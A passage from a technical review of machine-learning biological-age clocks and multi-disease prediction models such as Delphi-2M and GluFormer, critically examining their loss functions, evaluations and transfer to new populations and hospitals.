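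The "correct" answers were also assumptions. Qi and colleagues expected accelerated aging in Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. They expected none in dilated cardiomyopathy, which enlarges and weakens the heart, or in dysplasia (abnormal cells, here in the lung), because neither had a known link to it, though possibly only because nobody has looked for one. Two of the three works they cite for these expectations are brain-age studies, so the expectations are partly based on other aging clocks. For the last two diseases, a model was counted as right if it found no significant difference. That result is more likely with few samples, and only 50 samples came from people with dysplasia.

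The perfect result also depended on the settings. When Qi and colleagues raised the margin above seven years, the error on healthy people grew and the answers for Alzheimer's disease, macular degeneration and dysplasia all became wrong. Another part of the loss rewards the network for relying on genes already linked to aging, and changing its settings also strongly affected the answers. Qi and colleagues chose the settings by hand. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so five correct answers at one setting are weak evidence that the method works.

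### Teaching the network comparisons

Even if nobody knows the biological age of a man with diabetes, it seems reasonable that his estimate should be higher than it would be with normal blood sugar. In *Biological Age Estimation From the Age Gap Using Deep Learning*, Moon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a type of transformer network on comparisons of this kind, using check-up results from 151,281 people at a hospital centre in Seoul. The network directly estimates the gap between a person's biological and actual age, then adds it to their actual age.

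For the morbidity loss, the software copies a sick person's results and replaces the measurements related to the disease with normal values. The network estimates a gap for both versions, and the loss is

max(0, average of [γ − *g*(original) + *g*(corrected)])

Here *g* is the estimated gap and γ is the difference the network should reach. If γ were 2 and a man's gap were 1.5 with his real blood sugar and 0.5 with a normal value, his contribution would be 1. The paper prints the last plus sign as a minus, which would push both gaps upwards, but the description of the method requires a plus. The loss averages over many patients, so a large difference in some can offset a difference in the wrong direction in others. It also provides little information when drugs already keep a patient's blood pressure or blood sugar normal, because the real and normal values are then almost the same.

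The mortality loss is 1 + *r*, where *r* is the correlation between people's gaps and the time until they died. The loss is lowest, at zero, when *r* is −1, meaning that larger gaps always go with earlier deaths.

Neither loss needs anyone's true biological age, but the losses can't be used to determine how many years a disease adds, because doubling every gap leaves the correlation unchanged and the developers choose γ. Another, very weak term in the loss pulls the gaps towards a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model's gaps are therefore better read as a ranking than as years.

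When the model was trained on everyone, the average gap was negative for people with normal results, positive for people with disease, and in between for the predisease group. The model overestimated age in every group when it was trained only on people whose results were all normal. Moon and colleagues conclude that a more varied training population works better.

Much of the first result follows from how they trained the model. They defined disease as diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats, using the same measurements that the morbidity loss altered. For example, the model had learned to raise the gap when blood sugar was high, and they then tested whether people with high blood sugar had larger gaps. The larger gaps in people with cancer or cardiovascular disease are better evidence, because the morbidity loss did not use those diagnoses. However, the training data included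 people with these diseases, and their deaths could contribute to the mortality loss.

The comparison with healthy-only training was very uneven. Only 500 men and 4,158 women had entirely normal results. With 70% of each group used for training, the male model learned from about 350 men in the healthy-only version and 55,000 when men with disease were included. Most people with normal results were between 20 and 40, so the healthy-only model was also trained on few older people. Moon, Yoon and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Development of deep biological ages aware of morbidity and mortality*, an earlier account of the model, that the morbidity loss cannot work without sick people.

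The table, from that earlier account, shows average gaps in years for men, using 18 measurements. The ordinary network learned to predict actual age. The Klemera-Doubal method is an older statistical formula that assumes measurements change roughly linearly with age.

| Model | Trained on | Healthy men | Men at high risk | Men with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Strictly healthy | +0.3 | −5.0 | −16.9 |
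| Ordinary network | Everyone | +1.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Klemera-Doubal | Strictly healthy | −0.1 | +4.5 | +9.8 |
| Klemera-Doubal | Everyone | −0.8 | −5.6 | +2.4 |
| Seoul model | Strictly healthy | +1.9 | +3.5 | +5.9 |
| Seoul model | Everyone | −4.2 | −1.5 | +0.3 |

Neither way of training the ordinary network worked well for men with disease. When trained only on healthy people, it made these men look 17 years younger than they were. When trained on everyone, it made them look about their actual age, which removed the disease signal. Among men with diabetes, the healthy-only network gave an average gap of −31 years, while the Klemera-Doubal method, trained on the same healthy men, gave +18. At least one of these figures must be badly wrong. Part of the network's error probably comes from the drift towards the average age of its training group, which was mostly young adults, while men with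 diabetes are usually older.

The Seoul model trained only on healthy people did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Its gaps were too high, but the gap for men with disease was still 4.0 years above that for healthy men, compared with 4.5 years after training on everyone. It ranked the three groups correctly in five of the six combinations of sex and measurements. Subtracting the average gap of healthy controls would correct most of the upward shift without adding patients to the training data.

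The evidence on mortality may come only from men who died. Moon and colleagues divided 956 test samples into groups by age gap and compared how long people in each group lived. The captions describe the curves as showing people "with death events". The numbers fit this, because 15% of the 2,240 men who died is 336, close to the sizes of the three random test sets (334, 306 and 316). The 2023 account uses the same 956 samples for men alone. If everyone in the analysis had died, it can show whether men with large gaps died sooner than other men who died, but not whether they were more likely to die. Some men probably count more than once, because the three test sets came from the same population.

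Restricting the analysis to people who died also makes time to death depend partly on the date of the check-up. Follow-up ended in December 2020, so a man examined in early 2018 could be included only if he died within three years, while a man examined in 2004 could have lived another 16. This may be why actual age was almost unrelated to time to death in the 2023 results, with a correlation of −0.01 in men and +0.11 in women. The correlations for the model's gap were −0.32 and −0.22. In the 2025 paper, the survival difference between women with large and small gaps was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

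Moon and colleagues also acknowledge that they classified people with missing values for the relevant tests as normal, so the strictly healthy group may include people with undiagnosed disease. They add that all the data came from volunteers at one centre and that they did not test the model anywhere else.

### Keeping a healthy reference and adjusting the data

Another approach is to keep sick people out of the training labels and make their data more comparable with the healthy data. In *A blood aging clock defines disease-induced deviation from healthy molecular aging*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with gene expression in blood. They developed the clock using 5,808 healthy people and aimed to reduce differences between the training data and the samples the clock would later score.

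Their main tool was correlation alignment, or CORAL. It compares how a network's internal values vary together in two sets of samples. In its standard form, the penalty is

‖*C*₁ − *C*₂‖² / 4*d*²

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the covariance matrices of the two sets and *d* is the number of internal values. Training lowers this penalty along with the error in age, so the network comes to favour features that vary in the same way in both sets. If two laboratories use different equipment, this can stop the network from relying on features that the equipment distorts. CORAL does not need the ages of the new samples, which makes it attractive when their correct labels are unknown.

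Li and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.01 and added a second penalty of the same weight to reduce the usual bias at young and old ages. The final clock combines 15 networks. Its average error was 3.47 years on held-out samples from the original datasets. They warn that this figure is probably too low because they had used those samples to choose the genes. The error was 5.81 years on 530 healthy people from nine other datasets.

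On average, COVID-19 patients had a gap 9.34 years larger than that of healthy controls in the same dataset. Patients with sepsis or influenza also had raised gaps, but patients with major depression did not. In a separate dataset, the average gap rose during acute COVID-19 and then fell, ending about 1.25 years above its level before infection. Li and colleagues could not match samples from the same person, so some of that remaining difference may reflect differences between the people sampled before and after infection.

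The gap mostly disappears after recovery, so it cannot be nine years of permanent aging. Li and colleagues interpret it as a temporary departure from the healthy pattern. That is a reasonable use of the clock, but its "years" then measure disturbance in the blood, much of it due to the immune response.

Alignment can also remove the signal of the disease it is supposed to help measure. Suppose an internal value has a variance of 1 in healthy people, and a disease raises the value by 4. If half of the new samples come from patients, the variance is 5, and CORAL penalizes the difference. The network can lower the penalty by responding less to the disease. If every new sample comes from a patient, the variance is still 1 and there is no penalty, because adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the covariance. The risk therefore depends on the mix of patients and healthy people in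 the new data. Li and colleagues describe the target as the samples to be predicted, but their methods section does not specify whether those included patients.

The large COVID-19 gap shows that alignment did not erase all of the disease signal, and the low weight may have helped. But Li and colleagues chose between versions with and without CORAL by their accuracy on healthy people. To measure how much disease signal CORAL removes, they would have to compare those versions on patients.

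Their earlier processing carries a similar risk. They used software to remove differences between datasets, set to preserve the effects of age but not those of disease. In the COVID-19 data, 469 of the 616 samples came from patients. Suppose a disease raises a gene's activity from 10 to 14 and three quarters of a dataset's samples come from patients, so the average is 13. If the software lowers that average to match a healthy dataset at 10, the patients fall to 11 and the controls to 7. The patients then look almost normal, while the healthy controls look abnormal. Subtracting the controls' gap would recover the difference if the clock's predictions changed in proportion to gene activity, but a neural network's predictions may not.

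Ecker and colleagues corrected their organ clocks for the same age bias more carefully. They warn that standard corrections can remove differences linked to disease, so they estimated the effect of age separately from the effects of sex and of existing and future illness. Kidney age gaps were still 2.3 to 2.5 years larger in people with chronic kidney disease than in healthy people, even though the clocks were trained only on healthy people. But this method requires knowing who has the disease, so it would not preserve differences linked to undiagnosed illness.

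The blood clock also cannot score a new patient from one blood sample alone, because it needs a group of samples for the adjustments and healthy controls for the baseline.

### Training on death instead of age

The missing label is a problem only if the network is trained to predict age. A clock trained on mortality uses data on who died and when, so it can include people with any disease, provided there are enough of them. Its developers fit a model of the death rate, then express each person's risk as an age.

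The conversion works because death rates rise at a steady pace in adulthood. *Quantitative characterization of biological age and frailty based on locomotor activity records* uses the logarithm of a person's relative death rate as a measure of biological age. It gives the usual rate of increase as about 0.085 per year, which doubles the risk of death roughly every eight years. A person whose risk is *R* times the average for their age therefore has a gap of

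gap = ln(*R*) / 0.085

If a 60-year-old with kidney failure has three times the usual risk, the gap is 12.9 years and the biological age is about 73. Researchers can check this number by counting deaths among similar patients. The drawback is that "biological age" now means only risk of death.

Most comparisons favour this approach over training on age. *An unbiased comparison of 14 epigenetic clocks* followed 18,859 people for ten years and tested clocks based on chemical marks on DNA against 174 diseases. Newer clocks, trained on health, mortality or the pace of physical decline, clearly outperformed those trained on age. GrimAge, one of the newer clocks, uses DNA marks that stand in for blood proteins and smoking history, according to *Epigenetic Clocks and EpiScore for Preventive Medicine*. But the gains for individual prediction were modest. Adding a clock to traditional risk factors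 improved classification by more than one percentage point for only 32 of the 176 significant links between a clock and a disease.

Studies of other data support the same conclusion. *NMR metabolomic modeling of age and lifespan* compared several models based on substances in the blood. The one trained on mortality was most strongly linked to death and was the only one that predicted all five diseases tested, including dementia and cancer. In *Multimodal Ageing Biomarkers and Plasma Proteomic Signatures Associated with All-Cause Mortality*, an updated GrimAge predicted death better than any of eleven clocks based on proteins from particular organs, but it was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis also included brain scans, mental ability and walking speed.

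Clocks trained on death should be expected to predict death better than other clocks, as *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* points out. Predicting disease is a harder test, and a score trained on mortality did poorly on it in one study. *A Biomarker-based Biological Age in UK Biobank* (Chan, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) studied 141,254 participants who were healthy when they joined. For predicting hospital admission, the mortality score had a C-index (similar to the AUC, but allowing for different lengths of follow-up) of only 0.504 in men and 0.518 in women, close to guessing. A clock trained on age reached 0.615 and 0.586.

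That is weaker support for age-trained clocks than it seems, because actual age alone, at 0.636 and 0.606, did better than both the clock and the mortality score. The clock may have beaten the mortality score only because it tracked age. If Chan and colleagues fitted the mortality score to the healthy group, it also had few deaths to train on, since only 1.7% of those participants died of chronic disease.

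Too few deaths would be a serious obstacle for rare diseases too. A disease that disables people without killing them would barely affect a mortality-trained clock, however many patients had it. *Progress in biological age research* notes that sudden events can also distort the training data, which is a reason to exclude accidents, as Moon and colleagues did. Death records solve the problem of the missing label, but a mortality-trained network still has to extrapolate when a patient has a disease missing from its training data.

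### What a fair trial would need

Chan and colleagues built some clocks from healthy participants and others from the whole of UK Biobank. Adding the clock to actual age raised the C-index for death by 0.008 among healthy men and by 0.056 in the whole male population. The people tested changed along with the people used for training, so the larger rise is not strong evidence for mixed training. Risk of death varies more among sick people, so almost any measure of health would add more information in the second group.

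As when measuring the harm from leaving out a diagnosis, a fair trial would use training groups of equal size and test every clock on the same people. It would need at least these versions, all with the same network design:

| Training group | What the network learns | What the version shows |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Actual age | How well the usual method works |
| Mixed | Actual age | Whether adding patients erases the disease signal |
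| Mixed | Actual age, with a margin for the sick | Whether DeepQA's loss prevents this |
| Mixed | Comparisons between sick and corrected records | Whether the Seoul method prevents this |
| Healthy | Risk of death | Whether the outcome matters more than the patients |
| Mixed | Risk of death | Whether an age label is needed at all |

The healthy and mixed groups should have the same spread of ages. In Seoul, this would have meant drawing about 350 men from the whole population whose ages matched those of the 350 strictly healthy men. Every version would perform poorly with groups this small, so a larger cohort with more healthy older people would be better.

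Researchers should judge each version by how well its age gaps predict patients' survival and later health, rather than by its error on healthy people's ages or a list of diseases assumed to speed up aging. Among people of the same age with the same disease, a larger gap between predicted and actual age should mean earlier death, more hospital admissions or greater loss of organ function. For every version, researchers should subtract the healthy controls' average gap from the patients' gaps, so that a uniform upward shift does not count as a failure. They should also fix settings such as DeepQA's margin before looking at the patients' results, and train each version with several random seeds.

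None of the three new methods has been tested by training on people with some diseases and then scoring people with a different one, which is the test that matters most for a rare disease. DeepQA and the Seoul model were both trained on people with the conditions on which their developers judged them. Researchers could train the mixed versions on people with diabetes, heart disease and cancer but leave out everyone with kidney failure, then score the kidney patients. If mixed training gave those patients more stable and more informative gaps than healthy-only training, then training on some diseases would help with others. If it helped only with the diseases included, it would not help patients with a rare condition.

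## Do models trained on records of many diseases hold up in other populations?

The largest models that predict recorded diagnoses cover more than a thousand diseases. Researchers have tested some of these in other countries without changing them. The results are encouraging for new populations, but they provide less evidence about how well the models work for patients whose disease was rare or absent in the training data.

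### How Delphi-2M predicts the next diagnosis

Delphi-2M is a transformer that predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will occur, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Its input is a list of diagnoses, each paired with the age at which it was first recorded, such as high blood pressure at 52 and angina at 61. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes a vocabulary of 1,256 diagnosis codes plus death. The model also takes sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use as inputs but does not predict them. The developers inserted "no event" entries at random, about one every five years, to break up long periods without a diagnosis.

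The network produces a logit for each possible event *i* and converts it into a rate, λᵢ = e^logit. If Λ is the sum of all the rates, the chance that event *j* comes first is λⱼ/Λ and the average wait for the next event is 1/Λ. Suppose a woman's yearly rates are 0.02 for diabetes, 0.01 for death and 0.07 for everything else combined. Then Λ is 0.10, the average wait is ten years, and diabetes has a 20% chance of coming first.

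The loss has one part for the type of event and one for its timing. If event *j* happens after time *T*, they add up to

loss = −log λⱼ + Λ*T*

The first term is smaller when the model assigned a high rate to the event that occurred. The second term grows with every year without an event, so it penalises rates that are too high. Training therefore pushes the rates towards the frequencies in the data.

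This kind of training lets the model learn how dangerous a disease is. In one participant, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold.

### From Britain to Denmark

The developers trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and applied it unchanged to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. In both countries, they gave the model each person's history up to a fixed date and compared its predictions with diagnoses made one to two years later. They left out diagnoses from the first year because some follow within weeks of an acute illness or a related finding, which makes them easy to predict.

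Average AUC fell only slightly, from 0.69 in the British data to 0.67 in the Danish data, even though the Danish test was harder. The Danish registers cover the whole population instead of healthy volunteers, and they lack data on weight, smoking and alcohol. Most of the British participants in the comparison had also supplied training data, though from earlier years. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country tended to be easy to predict in the other, with a correlation of 0.76.

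But the researchers removed from the Danish records any diagnosis code that was not in UK Biobank, so the test covered a new country but no new diseases.

AUCs also varied widely between diseases, with a standard deviation of 0.09 in both countries. The Danish results cover 796 diagnosis codes, each with at least 25 cases. In a separate test on 100,639 UK Biobank participants held back from training, 906 diagnoses in men and 957 in women had enough cases to calculate an AUC. The AUC was above 0.5 for 97% of these diagnoses. The missing codes include some that apply to only one sex, as well as the rarest diseases.

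Even a high AUC for a rare disease would only mean the model can predict who will develop it. Patients who already have the disease need to know how well the model predicts a heart attack or death in people like them. To find out, researchers would have to group people by past diagnosis and test the model within each group.

Another difficulty is that Delphi-2M uses three-character codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and a single code often covers several rare conditions. Gaucher disease, which enlarges the liver and spleen, shares the code E75 with Fabry disease, which damages the kidneys and heart, so the model receives the same input for both.

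### Clues left by the way records are collected

Most UK Biobank participants joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to survive until then to be included. The training data therefore contain no deaths at younger ages, and Delphi-2M predicts almost none before 40. This also distorts what the model learns about deadly diseases, because cases diagnosed before recruitment come only from survivors. For example, someone who developed an aggressive cancer at 45 and died at 46 could not have joined at 50. Data on people over 80 are also too sparse for reliable predictions.

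Deaths suddenly appear in the data at recruitment, when staff also recorded participants' weight, smoking and drinking. A model could therefore wrongly link these factors to the jump in mortality. To prevent this, the developers moved the entries to random dates, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They think this probably also made the model underestimate the factors' true effects.

Delphi-2M's predictions also depend on where a diagnosis was recorded. UK Biobank combines participants' own reports with records from general practices, hospitals and registries, but not every source was available for every participant. For diseases found only in hospital records, the predicted rate was on average ten times higher in people who had other hospital records. Hospitals diagnosed 93% of sepsis cases, and the predicted rate of sepsis was eight times higher in people with any other hospital record.

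Some of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but some of it only reflects which records the researchers could obtain. The Danish diagnoses came from a hospital register, so almost any Dane with a recorded disease would resemble a British participant with hospital records. That could raise the predicted risk for most Danes with a medical history but leave their ranking by risk, and therefore the AUC, much the same.

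Developers often discard information about when and why doctors order tests, because they expect it to differ between hospitals. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, argue that discarding it can make a model transfer worse. Their network predicts death, the time until the next laboratory test and which of 21 possible tests will be missing. They trained it on intensive care patients admitted on weekdays and evaluated it on those admitted at weekends, when the pattern of testing differs. Its performance held up better than that of models that did not use the pattern of testing.

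The weekday and weekend patients came from the same Boston database, so a doctor's decision to order a test probably meant much the same in both groups. It may mean something different in another country, and the kidney injury networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested did worse when the timing of tests changed.

### A network trained on medical histories

Steinfeldt, Wild and colleagues (2025), in *Medical history predicts phenome-wide disease onset*, trained a simpler kind of network on 502,489 UK Biobank participants to predict 1,741 diseases and other outcomes. Its inputs are 14,444 types of record from before a person joined the cohort, including diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The researchers retracted an earlier version (Steinfeldt, Wild and colleagues, 2024) because it used general practice records that were available only for COVID-19 research. The 2025 article repeats the analysis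 without those records.

They trained 22 versions of the network, each without the participants from one of UK Biobank's 22 recruitment centres, and tested each version on the excluded centre. Adding the network's output to age and sex improved the ranking of patients for 1,546 outcomes (88.8%) and worsened it for 13.

The researchers then applied the network unchanged to 259,234 people in All of Us, an American cohort in which 45% of participants are not white. Of the 1,414 outcomes for which predictions had improved in UK Biobank and could be tested again, 1,115 (78.9%) were also predicted better in All of Us. For 78 outcomes, adding the network made the ranking of patients by risk significantly worse. The C-index, which measures that ranking, fell by 0.147 for acne and by 0.019 for osteoporosis.

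Steinfeldt and colleagues refitted the age-and-sex model to the American data but did not refit the network, which favoured the simpler model. However, for many diseases a model based only on age and sex is easy to outperform, so a network could lose much of its accuracy in a new country and still do better.

Their data also show why rare conditions matter to a risk score. Only 193 participants had a record of portal hypertension, raised pressure in the vein that carries blood to the liver, but 98 of them died during follow-up. About three quarters of participants had at least one type of record found in fewer than 1% of the cohort. However, the researchers dropped any type of record found in fewer than about 50 people. The score therefore leaves out any diagnosis that rare, although related drugs and complications may still raise the patient's predicted risk.

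Steinfeldt and colleagues tested their approach on COVID-19, a disease that was new to everyone. They used records from before the pandemic to predict each person's risks of pneumonia, sepsis and death, and combined these into a single score. Adding this score to age raised the C-index from 0.597 to 0.663 for severe COVID-19 and from 0.719 to 0.738 for fatal COVID-19. Among the 5% of people with the highest scores, 185 had died of COVID-19 by the end of the second wave, compared with 121 among the oldest 5%.

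This is a useful result for a disease with no training data. But only the outcome was new. The people being scored had medical histories like those in the training data, and the researchers could choose pneumonia and sepsis as substitutes because they knew how COVID-19 kills. A patient with an unseen disease has a history unlike those in the training data, even if the model was trained to predict the outcome, such as death.

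### GluFormer and people with diabetes

GluFormer appears to be a counterexample to the worry about training on healthy people. It is a foundation model, a model trained on a large general dataset and then reused for many tasks. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026, *A foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring data*) trained it on more than 10 million glucose readings from 10,812 adults, most of whom did not have diabetes. They tested it on 6,044 people from 19 other cohorts in five countries, including people with type 1, type 2 and gestational diabetes.

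One of these cohorts included 580 adults, with a median follow-up of 11 years. The quarter of participants with the highest GluFormer scores accounted for 66% of new diabetes cases and 69% of cardiovascular deaths. The lowest quarter accounted for 7% of new diabetes cases and no cardiovascular deaths.

The preprint *From Glucose Patterns to Health Outcomes* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sorts each glucose reading into one of 460 levels between 40 and 500 mg/dL and learns to predict the next level from the earlier ones. The network's internal values then summarise a person's readings as a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers fit a linear formula to those numbers to predict a particular result, such as HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months.

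For a new cohort, the researchers kept the network unchanged but fitted a new formula to that cohort's data and tested it on people left out of the fitting. In the 11-year study, the scores were HbA1c estimates from a formula fitted to the same 580 people. The result shows that the network's summary of a glucose trace is useful in new populations, but not whether a finished score would work there without refitting.

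Refitting a formula to a network's output can work even if the network treats unfamiliar readings arbitrarily. Glucose readings in GluFormer's training data were typically between 30 and 200 mg/dL, so a reading of 350 must have been rare. GluFormer represents each level by its own list of numbers, which starts out random, and its design does not encode that 350 is next to 351. The list for 350 may have stayed close to its random start. But it would be the same for every patient, so a formula fitted to people with diabetes could still relate it to their outcomes. Doing this for a rare disease would require enough patients with known outcomes.

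In another experiment, which needed no new formula, GluFormer generated artificial glucose traces for people in the outside cohorts, and the researchers compared summary figures, such as average glucose, with those from the real traces. Among 23 Israelis with type 2 diabetes, all the correlations were above 0.8. In several other cohorts, the correlations for measures of variability were lower. A high correlation doesn't rule out a systematic error, such as making everyone's glucose 20% too low.

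The generated traces improved when the model received more of a person's own readings. The average correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.90 as the researchers extended the input to ten days. A patient's own data can therefore make up for some of what was missing from training, but a score based on a single blood sample doesn't have these extra readings to draw on.

The 11-year results rest on few events. Only 42 people developed diabetes, and the 69.2% of cardiovascular deaths that fell in the top quarter could be as few as 9 of 13. Measured HbA1c showed no significant link with new diabetes in this cohort (*p* = 0.71), which is odd because doctors use it to diagnose the disease and it predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did in UK Biobank. GluFormer's advantage over HbA1c may partly reflect this unusually poor result.

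*GlucoFM* (Li, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares GluFormer with other glucose models. GluFormer's trained weights were unavailable, so the team trained its own version on data from 477 people. The comparison therefore tests GluFormer's design, but not the original model, which was trained on data from 10,812 people. Lutsker and colleagues warn that the original model may be less suitable for people with rare metabolic conditions because their participants were mostly healthy and came from a limited region.

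### More people, more diseases or more hospitals?

When developers add records from new places, they usually add people, diseases and hospitals all at once. A few results help to separate them.

Versions of Delphi-2M trained on more UK Biobank data performed better. The improvement came from adding people, since the cohort and diagnosis codes stayed the same. However, it was measured in other UK Biobank participants and may not extend to patients unlike them.

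Steinfeldt and colleagues started with a model that used each person's age, sex and conditions from the Charlson index, a standard list of serious illnesses. Adding the output of a neural network that used the full medical history improved predictions for 1,415 of the 1,741 outcomes. Both sets of predictions were for the same people, so the gain came from using more of their records. This result does not show that training on patients with one disease improves scores for patients with another.

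The evidence on adding hospitals is mixed. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) found that a model trained across many hospitals in eICU transferred well to individual hospitals, even compared with a model retrained on the hospital's own data. But a single hospital has far fewer patients than the whole database, so the advantage may have come from the number of patients rather than the variety of hospitals.

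*Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) compared training on one intensive care database with training on several together. For patients in MIMIC-IV, the newer Boston database, none of seven models improved at predicting circulatory failure within eight hours when trained on the combined data. Their AUCs ranged from 0.935 to 0.956 with Boston data alone and from 0.925 to 0.951 with the combined data. MIMIC-IV is large, so the extra patients may have added little to predictions in Boston.

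A 2022 experiment on eICU also found no benefit from more varied data. Researchers left hospitals out of training one at a time and expected models with access to the omitted data to do better, but they did no better. This may be because eICU's creators had already removed many differences between hospitals through the way they sampled and standardised the records. If so, the experiment is only weak evidence against using more varied data.

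The kind of variety in the training data also matters. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) lists differences between intensive care databases from three continents. Many concern the hospitals' equipment and software, or how often they run laboratory tests. Adding a hospital with different software can make the data more varied without adding any new diseases. Two of the databases do have a very different mix of patients, as one covers children and the other covers people with a suspected infection. According to the paper, someone building a score for general adult intensive care would probably exclude data as different as the children's. Developers may therefore leave out patients who would make the training data more medically varied.

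Researchers could isolate the effect of adding hospitals by comparing a model trained on 10,000 patients from one hospital with a model trained on 500 patients from each of twenty hospitals, with the same mix of diagnoses in both groups. They could then keep the hospitals fixed and vary the diagnoses.

### One disease in six hospitals

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, tested models for a single disease across six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. All the patients had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The models were a standard survival equation and two methods based on decision trees, not neural networks. They were trained at one hospital at a time, and the researchers measured calibration at the others by the average gap between predicted and observed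 risk of recurrence.

Models trained on patients who had surgery without chemotherapy at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore were off by less than 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but by nearly 35 in Graz, Austria. About 22% of the Johns Hopkins patients were alive without a recurrence after five years, compared with about 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz. If the researchers had tested only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, the models would have seemed to work well in other populations.

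Most of the error in Graz could come from this difference in overall risk. A model that predicted the Johns Hopkins rate for Graz would be wrong by 40 points on average. The models used the number of liver tumours as an input, and Graz patients averaged only 1.1, compared with 2.9 at Johns Hopkins. The models still overestimated the risk in Graz, so either they had learned too little from 157 patients or the hospitals also differed in something that nobody recorded.

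Bertsimas and colleagues tried to make the models more robust by weighting the training patients. They divided each hospital's patients into eight groups by predicted risk, then used a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) to estimate how large each group should be in the wider population. If 10% of a hospital's patients were in a group that should contain 20%, each of those patients would count double. In the surgery-only analysis, weighting improved average calibration at the other hospitals for models from three of the five training hospitals. In the analysis of patients who also had chemotherapy, it did so for four of the five. Weighting hardly changed the ranking of patients in either analysis.

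They call this a correction for concept shift, which is a difference between populations in the outcomes of patients with the same measurements. But the weights depend on a patient's predicted risk, which is calculated from those measurements, so they change the mix of patients and not the outcomes of patients with the same measurements. If better care in Graz halved the risk of otherwise identical patients, the model could not learn this from reweighted Johns Hopkins records.

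They also suggest that a hospital choose a published model from a place with a similar five-year recurrence rate. In the surgery-only analysis, the model from the most similar hospital always had the best or second-best calibration. The hospital would need to know its own five-year results, which it could also use to recalibrate a model. A model from a similar hospital isn't always useful. The model from Graz was well calibrated in Cleveland, but it gave most patients a risk between 20% and 45%, and using it to choose who should have chemotherapy was little better than treating everyone.
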